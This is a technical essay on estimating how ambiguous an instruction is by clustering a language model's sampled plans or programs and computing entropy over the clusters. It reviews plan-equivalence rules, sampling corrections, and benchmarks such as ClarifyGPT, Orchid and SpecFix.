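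Adding up the probabilities of plans, instead of counting the plans, works badly when they differ in length. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words). If each token has a probability of 0.9, a plan of 30 tokens has a probability of about 4%, and a plan of 300 has about 2 in 100 trillion. A terse plan would then almost completely outweigh a wordy plan for the same dinner. Researchers often correct for this by averaging the log probability over the length of the text, which in effect assumes that longer texts are no more uncertain than short ones. Counting avoids the problem and also works with commercial models whose probabilities are not available. Little seems to be lost by counting, since McCabe and colleagues found that the two methods gave almost identical distributions over clusters on average.

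### What goes wrong with long plans

Most of the answers in those experiments contained a single claim, but a plan contains many, so two plans can agree on some and differ on others. They can contain the same steps in a different order. One can be a less detailed version of the other, or contain everything in the other plus an extra step. They can also match in every word except a date, which could make some people arrive a week late.

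Farquhar and colleagues found that samples can differ in level of detail even when the answers are short. They asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. One sample gave the year 1998 and two gave 1 October 1998. The algorithm put the year and the full date in different clusters and flagged the answer as a likely confabulation, although the samples agreed. The day probably did not matter for that question, but it would matter in a plan to book a restaurant.

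They also encountered reordering when they had GPT-4 write short biographies. A regenerated sentence might describe the person's family where the original described a profession, because the model was uncertain about which fact to mention next, and not necessarily about the facts. So they split each biography into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. For each question, they then calculated semantic entropy over the new answers and the original claim.

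We could treat a plan the same way, asking questions such as "Which restaurant?" and "What time?". This shows where the plans differ, but the separate entropies do not necessarily add up to the entropy of the plan. If the model books Da Marco at 7:00 half the time and the Thai restaurant at 8:00 the other half, each question has 1 bit of entropy and so does the whole plan, but the entropies of the two questions sum to 2 bits. Farquhar and colleagues average the entropies of a claim's questions instead, but an average over a whole plan would fall whenever someone added a question with an obvious answer.

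Without such a split, long plans may never match. In *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.83 between the length of Llama-3.1-8B's answers and the number of clusters. Once every sample has its own cluster, the entropy estimated from cluster counts is the logarithm of the number of samples. Ten plans for slightly different dinners at Da Marco then get the same entropy, 3.32 bits, as ten unrelated plans for the evening.

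### Order, actions and states

In classical planning, a branch of AI, a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a formally described situation to a goal. Researchers have long needed to define when two plans are the same, because a planner that returns a thousand trivial variations of one plan is not very useful.

Take two plans for the team dinner:

- Plan A: find a free table, reserve it, email the team.
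- Plan B: find a free table, email the team, reserve it.

Suppose a model writes two plans five times each in ten samples. The entropy is 1 bit if we count them as different plans and 0 if we count them as the same plan.

Katz, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Some Orders Are Important*, note that existing planners either treated every ordering as a separate plan or ignored order altogether. They propose letting the user pick a set X of actions whose relative order matters. Two plans are equivalent if they contain the same actions the same number of times and deleting every action outside X leaves the same sequence in both. Plans A and B are different if X consists of reserving and emailing, but equivalent if X consists of finding and reserving.

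Their example, applied to the dinner, has three plans, which are A, B and a plan C that emails the team first. If each is equally likely, the entropy is 1.58 bits when the order of all steps matters and 0 when order doesn't matter. If only the order of reserving and emailing matters, B and C fall into one group because both email the team before reserving, and the entropy is 0.92 bits.

They wanted this rule partly because users may have preferences about order that are missing from the formal description of the task. They chose the important actions by hand for 52 sets of planning problems. In the most extreme case, the number of plans fell from about 4 million to 8. If all the plans were equally likely, the entropy would fall from about 22 bits to 3 without any change to the task.

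Other methods measure how far apart two plans are. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2011), in *Planning with Partial Preference Models*, define three distances, each running from 0 to 1. If A(p) is the set of actions in plan p, the distance by actions is

δ_A(p, p′) = 1 − |A(p) ∩ A(p′)| / |A(p) ∪ A(p′)|

The fraction is the number of actions the plans share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The distance by causal links, δ_CL, uses the same formula with links in place of actions. A causal link connects two actions when one produces something the other needs. For example, finding a free table makes it possible to reserve it.

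The distance by states ignores what the agent does and compares the situations it passes through. A state is a set of facts that are true at one moment, and two states differ by

Δ(s, s′) = 1 − |s ∩ s′| / |s ∪ s′|

If the longer plan passes through k states after the start and the shorter one through k′, then

δ_S(p, p′) = (1/k) [Σ Δ(sᵢ, s′ᵢ) + (k − k′)]

where the sum runs over the k′ steps that both plans have. Each step that the shorter plan lacks counts as a complete difference. A variant assumes instead that the agent stays in its final state while the other plan continues.

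In the worked example, two plans that share two of their three actions have a distance of 0.5 by actions and 4/7 (0.57) by causal links. Another pair shares no actions, so its distance by actions is 1. Its distance by states is lower, at 13/18 (0.72), or 0.5 under the variant, because plans with no actions in common can still pass through similar states.

For the dinner, let a state be the set of steps completed so far. Plans A and B match after the first and last steps. After the second, A has found and reserved a table, while B has found a table and emailed the team, so their states share one step out of three and differ by 2/3. The average difference over the three steps is 2/9, or about 0.22.

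| Rule for counting A and B as the same plan | Result | Plan entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Identical sequence of steps | Different | 1 bit |
| Same actions in any order | Same | 0 bits |
| Same actions, and the order of reserving and emailing matters | Different | 1 bit |
| Same actions, and the order of finding and reserving matters | Same | 0 bits |
| Distance by states below 0.1 | Different | 1 bit |
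| Distance by states below 0.3 | Same | 0 bits |
| Same final state | Same | 0 bits |

The last rule seems the most sensible only when the restaurant has a free table. If the restaurant is full, plan A ends with no email or with one that names another place, while under plan B the team already has an invitation to the full restaurant.

Clustering plans by distance also requires a cut-off, and no single cut-off on shared actions would handle every kind of difference. In *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues (2023) compare two 15-step plans for moving crates that differ only in which truck they use. Nine of the steps mention the truck, so the plans' similarity by actions is only 0.25, a distance of 0.75. Their similarity by states is 0.79. The paper proposes a measure that compares when and in what order the plans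 achieve each part of the goal, which gives the pair a similarity of 1.

Suppose two plans use the same truck for all the deliveries, but the last step of one puts a crate in the wrong place. The plans share 14 of 16 actions, so their distance by actions is 0.125. Any cut-off loose enough to group plans that differ only in which truck they use would also group these two. Comparing the goals achieved would catch the error, but it requires a formal list of goals, which an instruction in ordinary language does not provide.

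### Grouping programs by what they do

If the plans are programs, a computer can run them and compare the results. Textual entailment is a very poor way to group programs. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had five models write programs for 1,711 problems in Python, Java and SQL, with eleven programs per problem. On over 80% of the Python and SQL problems, the entailment test put all eleven programs in one cluster, whether or not they did the same thing. The resulting entropy was close to useless for telling correct programs from wrong ones. On Python, for four of the five models, a randomly chosen wrong program had higher entropy than a correct one only 50% to 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

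For plan entropy, this error is especially misleading. A faulty comparison would give a zero that looked exactly like agreement among the plans.

They replaced the entailment test with a language model that judges whether two programs would give the same output for every valid input. They call the entropy over the resulting clusters *functional entropy*. The figure for Python rose to between 83% and 86%. To check the judge, they ran the programs for some of the problems. In 93% to 97% of clusters with more than one program, all the programs gave matching results, so the judge seldom merged programs that behaved differently. It more often separated programs that behaved alike. In Python, 10% to 18% of programs fell outside the main cluster of programs with the same outputs. In SQL the figure was 42% to 45%, but this is an upper bound because the check there showed only whether a query passed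 or failed.

Bouchard and colleagues regard these false splits as the safer error, since they make the model look less certain than it is. That is fair when the aim is to find bugs, but when the aim is to judge an instruction, a false split makes a clear instruction look vague. The splits did little harm to their results, which depended on ranking programs by entropy, because a ranking can stay correct even if every score is somewhat too high. But inflated scores would trigger a rule such as "ask the user if entropy exceeds 1 bit" too often.

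Running the programs avoids relying on a judge's opinion, but it requires choosing inputs. Allamanis and Yin (2025), in *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs*, have a language model read two programs and write inputs on which they might differ. The computer runs both programs and returns the outputs to the model, which tries again if they match. One mismatch proves that the programs are different, but programs that match on every input tried may still differ on another. Allamanis and Yin compared programs that passed a benchmark's unit tests with the benchmark's own solutions and found differences in 18.7% of cases, after allowing for errors in their filter.

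The filter exists because some differences between outputs do not matter. If a task asks for the positions of certain items in a list without specifying an order, [3, 4] and [4, 3] are equally good answers. A harder case is counting how often a word appears in a text, ignoring capitals. Two programs agreed until the input contained the Greek letters ΣΣ, which one converted to σς and the other to σσ. Allamanis and Yin note that this difference might be irrelevant in a student exercise but important in software for several countries. The same two programs, with the same outputs, would then have an entropy of 0 bits in the exercise and 1 bit in the software.

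Comparing programs by executing them requires programs that give the same result each time, and it can miss side effects, meaning anything a program does besides returning a value. This is a serious limitation for agents, because sending an email or paying a deposit is entirely a side effect. The nearest equivalent for agents is to compare their tool calls and the resulting state.

### Degrees of similarity and containment

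Another response is to drop the clusters. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman replace them with a similarity score f for every pair of outputs:

SNNE = −(1/n) Σᵢ log Σⱼ exp(f(aᵢ, aⱼ)/τ)

Here n is the number of samples, aᵢ and aⱼ are two of them, and τ controls how strongly the closest matches dominate. For each sample, the inner sum is large if many other samples resemble it. The minus sign makes the score rise as the samples become less alike. If f equals a suitable constant within each cluster and minus infinity between clusters, the formula reduces to the ordinary entropy computed from cluster counts.

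SNNE's advantage over ordinary entropy is clear when every plan is in its own cluster. For example, one set of ten plans might have a similarity of 0.9 between any two, and another set of ten a similarity of 0.1. Both sets have an ordinary entropy of 3.32 bits. With τ = 1 and logarithms to base 2, SNNE is −4.64 for the similar plans and −3.66 for the dissimilar ones. SNNE correctly gives the dissimilar plans the higher value, but its values can't be read as entropies, because zero does not mean complete agreement and a difference of 1 does not mean one bit of uncertainty.

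The similarity score also has to reflect the differences that matter between plans. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman mostly used ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts have in common. Two long plans that differ only in the date would score as almost identical. Nguyen and colleagues note that code and mathematical expressions would need a different similarity function.

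Pairwise similarity also treats a coarser plan as slightly different from a more detailed one, although the detailed plan contains the coarser one but not vice versa. This one-way *containment* is hard to represent with clusters too. Suppose ten plans all book a table at Da Marco. Four do nothing else, three also order a cake, and three also hire a minibus. Each longer plan contains the short one, but neither longer plan contains the other, so no consistent rule can merge the short plan with both and still keep the longer plans apart. Three separate clusters give an entropy of 1.57 bits.

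Planning researchers resolve this in favour of the shorter plan. *Unifying and Certifying Top-Quality Planning* (2024) describes a version of the planning problem in which the planner may leave out any plan that contains another plan it has already found. Under this rule, all ten dinner plans reduce to booking the table, so the entropy is 0.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2027), in *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, go in the opposite direction. They draw an arrow from each answer to any more general answer that it entails, and let the most specific answers, which they call roots, collect the probability of everything they entail. A root r receives

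p′(r) = Σ p(c), summed over r itself and every cluster that r entails

They rescale these sums to add up to 1 and compute the entropy over the roots. In the dinner example, the cake plan and the minibus plan each have a sum of 0.7, which is their own 0.3 plus the 0.4 from the short plan. Rescaling changes each sum to 0.5, so the entropy is 1 bit.

They then multiply this entropy by 1 plus the share of pairs of roots that contradict each other. The team can have both a cake and a minibus, so the score stays at 1. If one of the two longer plans had booked the table for 7:00 and the other for 8:00, they would contradict each other, and the score would be 2.

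In tests on four sets of questions, this measure had the best average rank among those compared. It improved on semantic entropy by up to 7.1% on questions whose sampled answers had logical relations of this kind. But Dong, Liu and colleagues were measuring gaps in a model's knowledge and explicitly set aside uncertainty that comes from an ambiguous query. Their rule makes sense for facts because the answers "the early 20th century" and "the 1920s" do not conflict. A vague plan is different because the agent still has to fill in the details. If nine plans are "book a restaurant" and one is "book Da Marco", Da Marco is the only root and the entropy is 0, yet the agent may choose nine different restaurants when it carries out the nine vague plans.

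### The grouping is already a view of the task

None of these rules is correct for every instruction. Someone who only wants the team fed will treat a restaurant and a caterer as the same plan. The finance department may care only about the price, and a colleague with a nut allergy will want to know which kitchen prepares the food. Each could correctly cluster the same ten plans in a different way.

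Entropy follows these choices in a regular way. Shannon's condition on successive choices implies that

H(fine) = H(coarse) + average entropy within the coarse clusters

so merging clusters can lower the entropy or leave it alone, but never raise it. The original dinner request had 1.49 bits. If three of its five restaurant plans choose Da Marco and two the Thai restaurant, and this matters, the entropy is 1.97 bits. If all that matters is whether the agent asks first, it is 0.72.

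Two plans therefore belong in the same group if the person who gave the instruction would not mind which of them the agent carried out. Nguyen, Do and colleagues use distance between plans in place of preferences they do not know, assuming that plans with different actions or states are less likely to be equally good to the user. That assumption may be reasonable for offering someone a varied set of plans, but the two trucks show how it can fail.

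This makes the measure somewhat circular. To tell whether an instruction leaves out something important, the researcher needs to know what is important to its author, which may be what the instruction leaves out. If the manager never mentions the allergy, a clustering rule based on the text will probably merge a plan that checks the ingredients with one that doesn't, so the missing information leads to a low entropy estimate.

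Asking the instruction's author to sort the plans would solve this, but it takes more effort than answering a clarifying question. In experiments that delete a detail from a complete instruction, the deleted detail can guide the sorting instead. Otherwise, the best option may be to fix the grouping rule before sampling and report the entropy at more than one level of detail. Comparing two instructions' entropies means little unless both use the same rule, and even then a rule such as "the same final state" may be strict for one task and lax for another.

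### What ten samples can miss

Even with perfect clusters, a small sample can make the entropy estimate too low. Ten plans can fall into at most ten clusters, so the estimate can't exceed log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. If an instruction leads to twenty equally likely kinds of plan, the true entropy is 4.32 bits. Some of the ten plans will usually fall into the same cluster, so the estimate would average about 2.9 bits.

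The simple method of putting observed shares into the entropy formula has this bias in general, because it misses rare clusters completely and gives their probability to the common ones. McCabe and colleagues give an example in which the second most common cluster is half as likely as the most common, the third is a third as likely, and so on. With only five clusters, the rarest is expected to appear less than once in ten samples.

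If the model acts on a particular reading of an instruction with probability 0.1, the chance that the reading appears in none of ten samples is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35%. It takes 29 samples to bring that chance below 5%. For a reading with probability 0.02, the chance is 82% with ten samples, and it takes 149 samples to bring it below 5%.

By the same arithmetic, a model that departs from its most common plan 26% of the time will still produce ten identical plans in about one run out of twenty. Its true entropy is at least 0.8 bits, but the estimate from such a run is 0. Ten matching plans therefore do not establish that the model has a strong default, let alone that the instruction was clear.

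Ecologists have a similar problem when they try to estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they happen to catch. Their solution uses the species they have seen exactly once. If many of the observations are one-offs, there are probably more species to find. The Good–Turing estimate of *coverage*, the share of the total probability that belongs to clusters already seen, is

C = 1 − f₁/n

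where f₁ is the number of clusters with exactly one member and n is the number of samples. McCabe and colleagues use it to estimate the *semantic alphabet size*, which is the total number of clusters including those not yet seen. With k observed clusters, the estimate is k/C.

Suppose ten plans form clusters of 5, 3, 1 and 1. Two clusters have one member, so the coverage is 0.8 and the estimated number of clusters is 4/0.8, or 5. The simple entropy is 1.69 bits. A correction by the statisticians Chao and Shen multiplies each observed share p by the coverage to get a smaller share q = Cp, and then calculates

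H = −Σ q log₂ q / [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ]

The term in square brackets is the probability that a cluster with share q appears in the sample at least once. Dividing by it gives more weight to the rare clusters in the sample, to compensate for those the sample missed. In this example, the estimated entropy rises to 2.09 bits.

The Good–Turing estimate breaks down if all ten plans are different, because the coverage is then 0. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with a second estimate of the number of clusters, which they calculate from how strongly the outputs entail one another. They tested the methods on five models and four sets of questions, comparing estimates from ten samples with a reference value from 100. Their version had the smallest average squared error in all 20 combinations of model and question set. For one model on a set of biomedical questions, the error was 1.64 with the simple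 method, 0.96 with Chao and Shen's correction, and 0.78 with McCabe and colleagues' version.

The correction can also overestimate the entropy. For three questions, a model gave only two kinds of answer in 100 samples, one of them very rare, and the rare one happened to appear among the first ten. The corrected entropy was then about ten times too high.

For plans, clustering errors are probably a more common cause of overestimates. McCabe and colleagues took their clusters as given, but they warn that false splits can raise an estimate. A correction based on clusters with only one plan makes this worse, because a plan wrongly split from its cluster looks just like a rare one. If ten plans are really the same but the judge wrongly sets one apart, the true entropy is 0, but the simple estimate is 0.47 bits and Chao and Shen's correction raises it to 0.76.

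The correction also has no effect where it matters most, when all ten plans fall into one cluster. No cluster then contains just one plan, so the estimated coverage is 1 and the Chao–Shen entropy stays at 0. Only more samples, or a different way of sampling, could reveal a second reading of the instruction.

### Temperature and normalisation

*Temperature* is a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities for the next word. At temperature T, the sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a plan depends on a single word, which is "restaurant" with probability 0.8 and "caterer" with probability 0.2.

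| Temperature | Restaurant : caterer | Plan entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94 : 6 | 0.32 bits |
| 1 | 80 : 20 | 0.72 bits |
| 2 | 67 : 33 | 0.92 bits |

The instruction and the model are the same in every row. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at a temperature of 0.5, while Farquhar and colleagues, and many others since, sampled at 1. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman found that both 0.5 and 2 were worse than 1 for their measure. But all of them were looking for the setting that best predicted wrong answers. There is a more direct reason to choose 1 when measuring how the model distributes its plans, because the samples follow the model's own probabilities only at that temperature. The right temperature for predicting what a product will do is the one the product uses.

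The number of samples raises the same conflict between prediction and measurement. Bouchard and colleagues found that five extra programs predicted errors almost as well as ten. A few samples are enough for a rough ranking, but they give too low an estimate of the entropy in bits. The sample also includes one program that the model wrote by always choosing the most probable next word. Including it favours the most common cluster and so tends to lower the estimate a little further.

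Some researchers divide the entropy by its maximum to get a score between 0 and 1. Bouchard and colleagues divide by the logarithm of the number of programs and subtract the result from 1, so that complete agreement scores 1. Dividing by the maximum is harmless if every instruction gets the same number of samples, but otherwise the score also depends on how many samples were drawn. The dinner request's 1.49 bits are 45% of the maximum for ten samples. If a hundred samples fell into the same three clusters in the same proportions, the entropy would still be 1.49 bits but only 22% of the maximum, so the instruction would seem half as open.

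Dividing the entropy by the logarithm of the number of clusters doesn't have this problem, but it measures only how evenly the samples are spread across the clusters. The dinner request scores 0.94 because its three clusters are nearly equal in size. Two equal clusters and ten equal clusters would both score 1, although an agent facing ten equally likely plans has far more left to decide. Entropy in bits preserves that difference, provided that the number of samples, the temperature and the clustering rule are reported with it.

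## Programs written from ambiguous requirements

Programming provides the cleanest tests of whether ambiguity raises entropy. Researchers can take a clear requirement, reword it so that it has more than one meaning, and have a model write programs from both versions. They can then run the programs to see whether they behave differently. The original task also comes with test cases for the intended reading, so researchers can check whether programs that behave alike follow that reading or a wrong one.

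Programs differ from plans in ways that affect the entropy. The plan "book a restaurant" leaves the choice of restaurant until later, but a program has to do something definite with every input. An agent can also plan to ask the user first, which a sorting function cannot do. Differences in method mostly don't add to the entropy of programs, because two programs that sort a list by different methods return the same list and so belong to the same cluster.

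The entropy that remains once the reading is known, H(P|G,i), comes largely from free choice when a model writes plans, but largely from bugs when it writes programs. For example, if one program in ten accidentally drops the last item of the list, the entropy is 0.47 bits, although nobody could have meant that.

### ClarifyGPT's rule

*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) assumes that if a model's programs for one requirement behave differently, the model has interpreted the requirement in different ways. A language model first writes some difficult test inputs, and the system produces many more by making small changes to them, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. The system samples several programs, runs them all on these inputs and clusters those with identical outputs. It treats the requirement as ambiguous if there is more than one cluster, that is, if entropy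 is above zero. The system then gives the model one program from each cluster, and the model writes questions to find out which behaviour the user wants.

One example in the ClarifyGPT paper is "Write a function to sort a list of elements", which does not specify the order. ChatGPT alone wrote a function that sorted in descending order and failed the tests. With ClarifyGPT, it asked whether the order should be ascending or descending, and then wrote a correct function.

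The rule flagged 140 of 427 short Python tasks. Ten people answered the resulting questions, and the share of tasks that GPT-4 solved on the first attempt rose from 70.96% to 80.80%. When a language model answered instead of people, the share was 78.69%, compared with 73.77% for GPT-Engineer, a system that asks questions about every requirement. Asking selectively therefore seems to have helped, although the two systems' questions also differed in quality.

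This is weaker evidence about ambiguity than it looks, because the people who answered could see the test cases, including the expected outputs. Their answers could correct a model's mistakes as well as clarify the requirement. Mu and colleagues also did not check whether the 140 flagged requirements were ambiguous or whether the other 287 were clear.

A threshold of zero is also very sensitive to the number of samples. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 2% of its programs for a clear task. The chance that at least one of 5 programs contains the mistake is about 10%, but with 20 programs it is 33%. Drawing more samples improves the entropy estimate but makes this rule flag clear requirements as ambiguous more often.

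### Orchid: the same task with and without ambiguity

A better test starts with deliberately ambiguous requirements. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Orchid benchmark, built from 1,304 Python tasks. Each task has its original requirement and four ambiguous versions, each with a different type of ambiguity.

| Type | Example | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|
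| Lexical (a word) | Keep strings that contain a "pattern" | Literal text, or a search expression with wildcards |
| Syntactic (the grammar) | "Sort the list and return the unique elements in it" | "It" is the sorted list, or the original one |
| Semantic (a phrase) | Remove "duplicate occurrences" | Remove every copy, or keep the first |
| Vagueness (a missing detail) | Return "the product of the digits" | All the digits, or only the odd ones |

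DeepSeek-V3 wrote the ambiguous versions. For a core set of 328 tasks, half from the benchmark HumanEval+ and half from the harder BigCodeBench, people checked every version. The original behaviour had to remain a plausible reading, and at least one other reading had to lead to a program that behaved differently.

Each model wrote five programs per requirement, which makes ten pairs. The *conflict rate* is the share of pairs in which the two programs did not pass exactly the same tests. It behaves similarly to entropy. If four programs match and one differs, the conflict rate is 40% and the entropy is 0.72 bits. If the programs split three to two, the figures are 60% and 0.97 bits.

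| Conflict rate (%) | HumanEval+, clear | HumanEval+, ambiguous | BigCodeBench, clear | BigCodeBench, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14.09 | 28.29 | 22.80 | 31.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.83 | 17.45 | 17.07 | 26.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.67 | 22.07 | 16.89 | 28.06 |
| Claude 3.5 | 16.83 | 21.16 | 12.68 | 24.01 |
| CodeLlama | 23.96 | 38.61 | 50.12 | 47.62 |
| Between models | 30.60 | 36.45 | 51.04 | 57.28 |

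Conflict within a model rose in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was CodeLlama on BigCodeBench, where only 6% of its programs were correct even for the clear requirements. The two versions of a task use the same tests and settings and differ only in wording, so the rewording must have caused most of the increase. This is good evidence that ambiguity raises the spread of a model's programs on average.

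Clear requirements also produced conflict, and the amount varied with the tasks. DeepSeek-V3 had a conflict rate of 17.07% on clear BigCodeBench requirements and 17.45% on ambiguous HumanEval+ ones. A threshold that separated clear from ambiguous requirements on one benchmark would therefore fail on the other, even for the same model. Task difficulty probably explains this, since DeepSeek-V3 solved 81% of the clear HumanEval+ tasks at the first attempt but only 48% of the clear BigCodeBench tasks.

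The conflict rate between models was 57.28% on the ambiguous tasks, not much higher than the 51.04% on the same tasks without ambiguity. Models of very different ability disagree about half the time even without ambiguity, which makes it hard to use disagreement between models as a sign of ambiguity.

Ambiguity can also make programs less correct without making them conflict, depending on its type. On the HumanEval+ tasks, vagueness reduced correctness more than any other type for five of the six models tested, by 12.56 percentage points for GPT-4 and 11.46 for DeepSeek-V3. But a model given a vague request for "the product of the digits" will presumably multiply all of them every time, so its programs would agree and still be wrong if the author wanted only the odd ones. Yang, Hu and colleagues break down the conflict rate by type in only one case. Lexical ambiguity raised Qwen2.5-Coder's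 rate on BigCodeBench to 21.52%, which is below its average of 28.06% for all four types.

GPT-4's results on BigCodeBench should be read with some caution. Its correctness fell by 29 or 30 points under every type of ambiguity, while no other model lost much more than 10 points under any. Such a uniform drop looks more like a general difficulty with the rewritten prompts than the effect of four different types of ambiguity.

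The models are also old. GPT-4 dates from March 2023, and the newest model with a conflict rate, DeepSeek-V3, dates from December 2024. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, so they should have less conflict on clear requirements. Their conflict on ambiguous requirements could stay high or also fall, depending on how strongly they favour one reading.

Asking the models whether a requirement was ambiguous did not work any better. Claude 3.5 flagged at least 94% of the ambiguous versions of every type on both core benchmarks, but only about half of the requirements it flagged were ambiguous, roughly the same share as if it had flagged everything.

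### SpecFix: rewriting the requirement

Orchid makes clear requirements ambiguous, whereas SpecFix tries to make ambiguous requirements clear. This is the system behind the example of the "repeating" connections in a graph. In its final version, which Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025) describe in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation*, it works as follows:

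1. A language model extracts any worked examples from the requirement.
2. The same model writes 20 programs and a set of test inputs, and SpecFix puts programs with identical outputs into one cluster.
3. SpecFix calculates the entropy over the clusters and the *example consistency*, which is the average share of the worked examples that the programs get right. If the entropy is 0 and the consistency is 1, it leaves the requirement alone.
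4. Otherwise it chooses a program to aim for. If some clusters get every example right, it takes the largest of them. If none does, it takes a program from the largest cluster and has the model correct it to match the examples.
5. The model compares the chosen program with the rejected ones and makes a small change to the requirement, so that only the chosen behaviour fits.
6. SpecFix samples 20 programs from the new text. The aim is for entropy to fall and example consistency to rise, and it can repeat the process several times.

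One requirement is for a function that swaps the case of all letters in a message and replaces each vowel with the letter two places after it. In the worked example, "test" becomes "TGST", so the function has to swap the case of every letter, giving "TEST", and then replace E with G. Only 2 of DeepSeek-V3's 20 programs did this. The other 18 left the case of the vowels alone and returned "TgST". The entropy is 0.47 bits, so ClarifyGPT's rule would correctly flag the requirement, but a majority vote would pick the wrong behaviour.

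SpecFix chose the minority cluster because it matched the examples. It split the sentence in two and began the part about vowels with "Additionally". All of DeepSeek-V3's programs were then correct. ClarifyGPT's method, with a model answering its questions from the worked examples, produced five clarifications, including one about how to handle the letter y. None of the programs was correct afterwards.

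This requirement may not have been ambiguous. Jia and colleagues blame the lack of a linking word such as "then" between the two operations. But the requirement was to change the case of *all* letters, and 18 programs did not do that, so the spread may reflect a common mistake rather than two reasonable readings.

If the requirement had included no examples, SpecFix would have treated the largest cluster as the intended one. A successful rewrite of the requirement would then have lowered both the entropy, from 0.47 bits to 0, and the share of correct programs, from 10% to 0%.

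The "repeating" connections are the opposite case, since all 20 programs agreed and all failed the worked example. Of the connections (1, 2), (2, 3) and (2, 1), the example keeps only (2, 3), because (1, 2) and (2, 1) join the same two points. SpecFix detected the problem only because of the example. It corrected one of the programs and added the sentence "Only keep connections that appear exactly once in the input", after which DeepSeek-V3 consistently wrote the right program. The entropy was 0 both before and after the rewrite, although the model's interpretation had completely changed.

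(Read strictly, step 6 would reject this rewrite, because an entropy of 0 cannot fall. The system must be more lenient in practice.)

The wording of that requirement is ambiguous, but the instruction as a whole was not underspecified, because its example showed which meaning was intended. The model ignored the example and misread the requirement, which the zero entropy did not reveal. The same happened with a request for the surface area of a square pyramid with a given base edge and "height". All 20 programs used the vertical height, which gives an area of about 34.6 for the values in the worked example. The expected answer was 33, which is right only if "height" means the height of a sloping side.

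### Lower entropy without better programs

SpecFix changed 43.58% of the requirements across four models and three benchmarks. For those requirements, the share of correct programs rose by a relative 30.9%. Over the full benchmarks, it rose by 4.09 percentage points. Requirements rewritten with one model also improved other models' results by an average of 10.48%, which suggests that some of the faults were in the text and not only in how one model handled it.

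Most of the improvement seems to have come from the worked examples. Jia and colleagues also ran SpecFix without each of its two criteria. By their table of results, dropping entropy reduced the share of correct programs by 0.9 points on average, while dropping example consistency reduced it by 2.2. (The sentence that summarises the table swaps these two figures.)

In an appendix to an earlier version, Jia and colleagues report that, averaged over three runs with three models, entropy fell in about 80% of 389 rewrites, but the share of correct programs rose in only about a third. The system selected rewrites partly for lower entropy, so the 80% is unsurprising. Still, in many cases the model's programs became more alike without being correct more often.

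µFix, a competing method, shows the gap more plainly. It leaves the requirement as it is and adds an analysis of the worked examples to the prompt. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems, it lowered DeepSeek-V3's entropy from 0.5 to 0.1 bits while the share of correct programs stayed at about 37%. For GPT-4o, entropy fell from 0.6 to 0.3 bits and the share of correct programs also fell, from 32.3% to 30.5%.

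Reducing the variety of programs a model writes can also eliminate correct ones. On the short Python tasks of MBPP+, SpecFix raised the share of GPT-4o's programs that were correct from 78.2% to 80.6%. But the share of tasks for which GPT-4o wrote at least one correct program in ten attempts fell from 84.9% to 82.7%. On some tasks, apparently, only a minority of programs had been correct, and the rewriting eliminated them.

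Before any rewriting, average entropy was 0.1 to 0.2 bits on HumanEval+ and MBPP+ but 0.5 to 0.6 on LiveCodeBench. Much of this difference probably comes from bugs rather than ambiguity. LiveCodeBench's contest problems are much harder than the one-line exercises in the other two benchmarks, and the models solved only about a third of the contest problems.

Entropy also depends on the kind of output. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) reports entropies for formal specifications, which state precisely what a correct program must do, written by a model for 161 of the HumanEval+ tasks. The average was 1.44 bits with 5 samples and 2.84 with 30, and it was still rising at 50, whereas entropy over programs levelled off at about 20 samples in Jia and colleagues' trial. Specifications of the same goal can differ in how strict they are, and so can plans, so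 plan entropy may be much higher than these experiments with programs suggest.

### How much a zero is worth

In Orchid, DeepSeek-V3's conflict rate averaged 17.45% on the ambiguous HumanEval+ versions. With five programs per requirement, a requirement that causes any conflict has a conflict rate of at least 40%, so at most about 44% of these requirements caused any. For the other 56% or more, all five programs passed the same tests even though the requirements were ambiguous.

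The average of 6.83% on the clear requirements implies that at most 93% of them led to full agreement, so full agreement was at most 1.65 times as likely for a clear requirement as for an ambiguous one. Someone who starts with even odds and then sees five matching programs should be at most 62% confident that the requirement was clear. For GPT-4, the same calculation gives a limit of 75%.

These limits apply to agreement on test results, so two programs that fail the same tests in different ways count as matching. Comparing their full outputs would reveal more disagreement. The models also had hints about the original meaning. They may have seen these well-known tasks in training, and the rewording kept the function names. For example, the function that looks for a "pattern" is still named "filter_by_substring". Instructions outside a benchmark usually offer fewer such hints, so models may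 agree on them less often.

Models agree on a wrong reading often enough to matter. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) reports that Richter and Papadakis, in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, found models settling on a single wrong interpretation for 3% of HumanEval tasks, 10% to 16% of MBPP tasks and 18% to 32% of LiveCodeBench tasks. Deliberately underspecifying the requirements raised the rate by up to 5.5 times.

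Some of this agreement may come from shared errors rather than ambiguity. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) notes that programs sampled from one model, or even from different models, tend to contain the same mistakes.

Clarifying questions did not reliably fix the problem on Richter and Papadakis's altered MBPP tasks. After one round, models agreed on a wrong interpretation in 37% to 77% of cases, more than before the questions. The questions came from differences among the sampled programs, so they could miss a point on which all the programs agreed.

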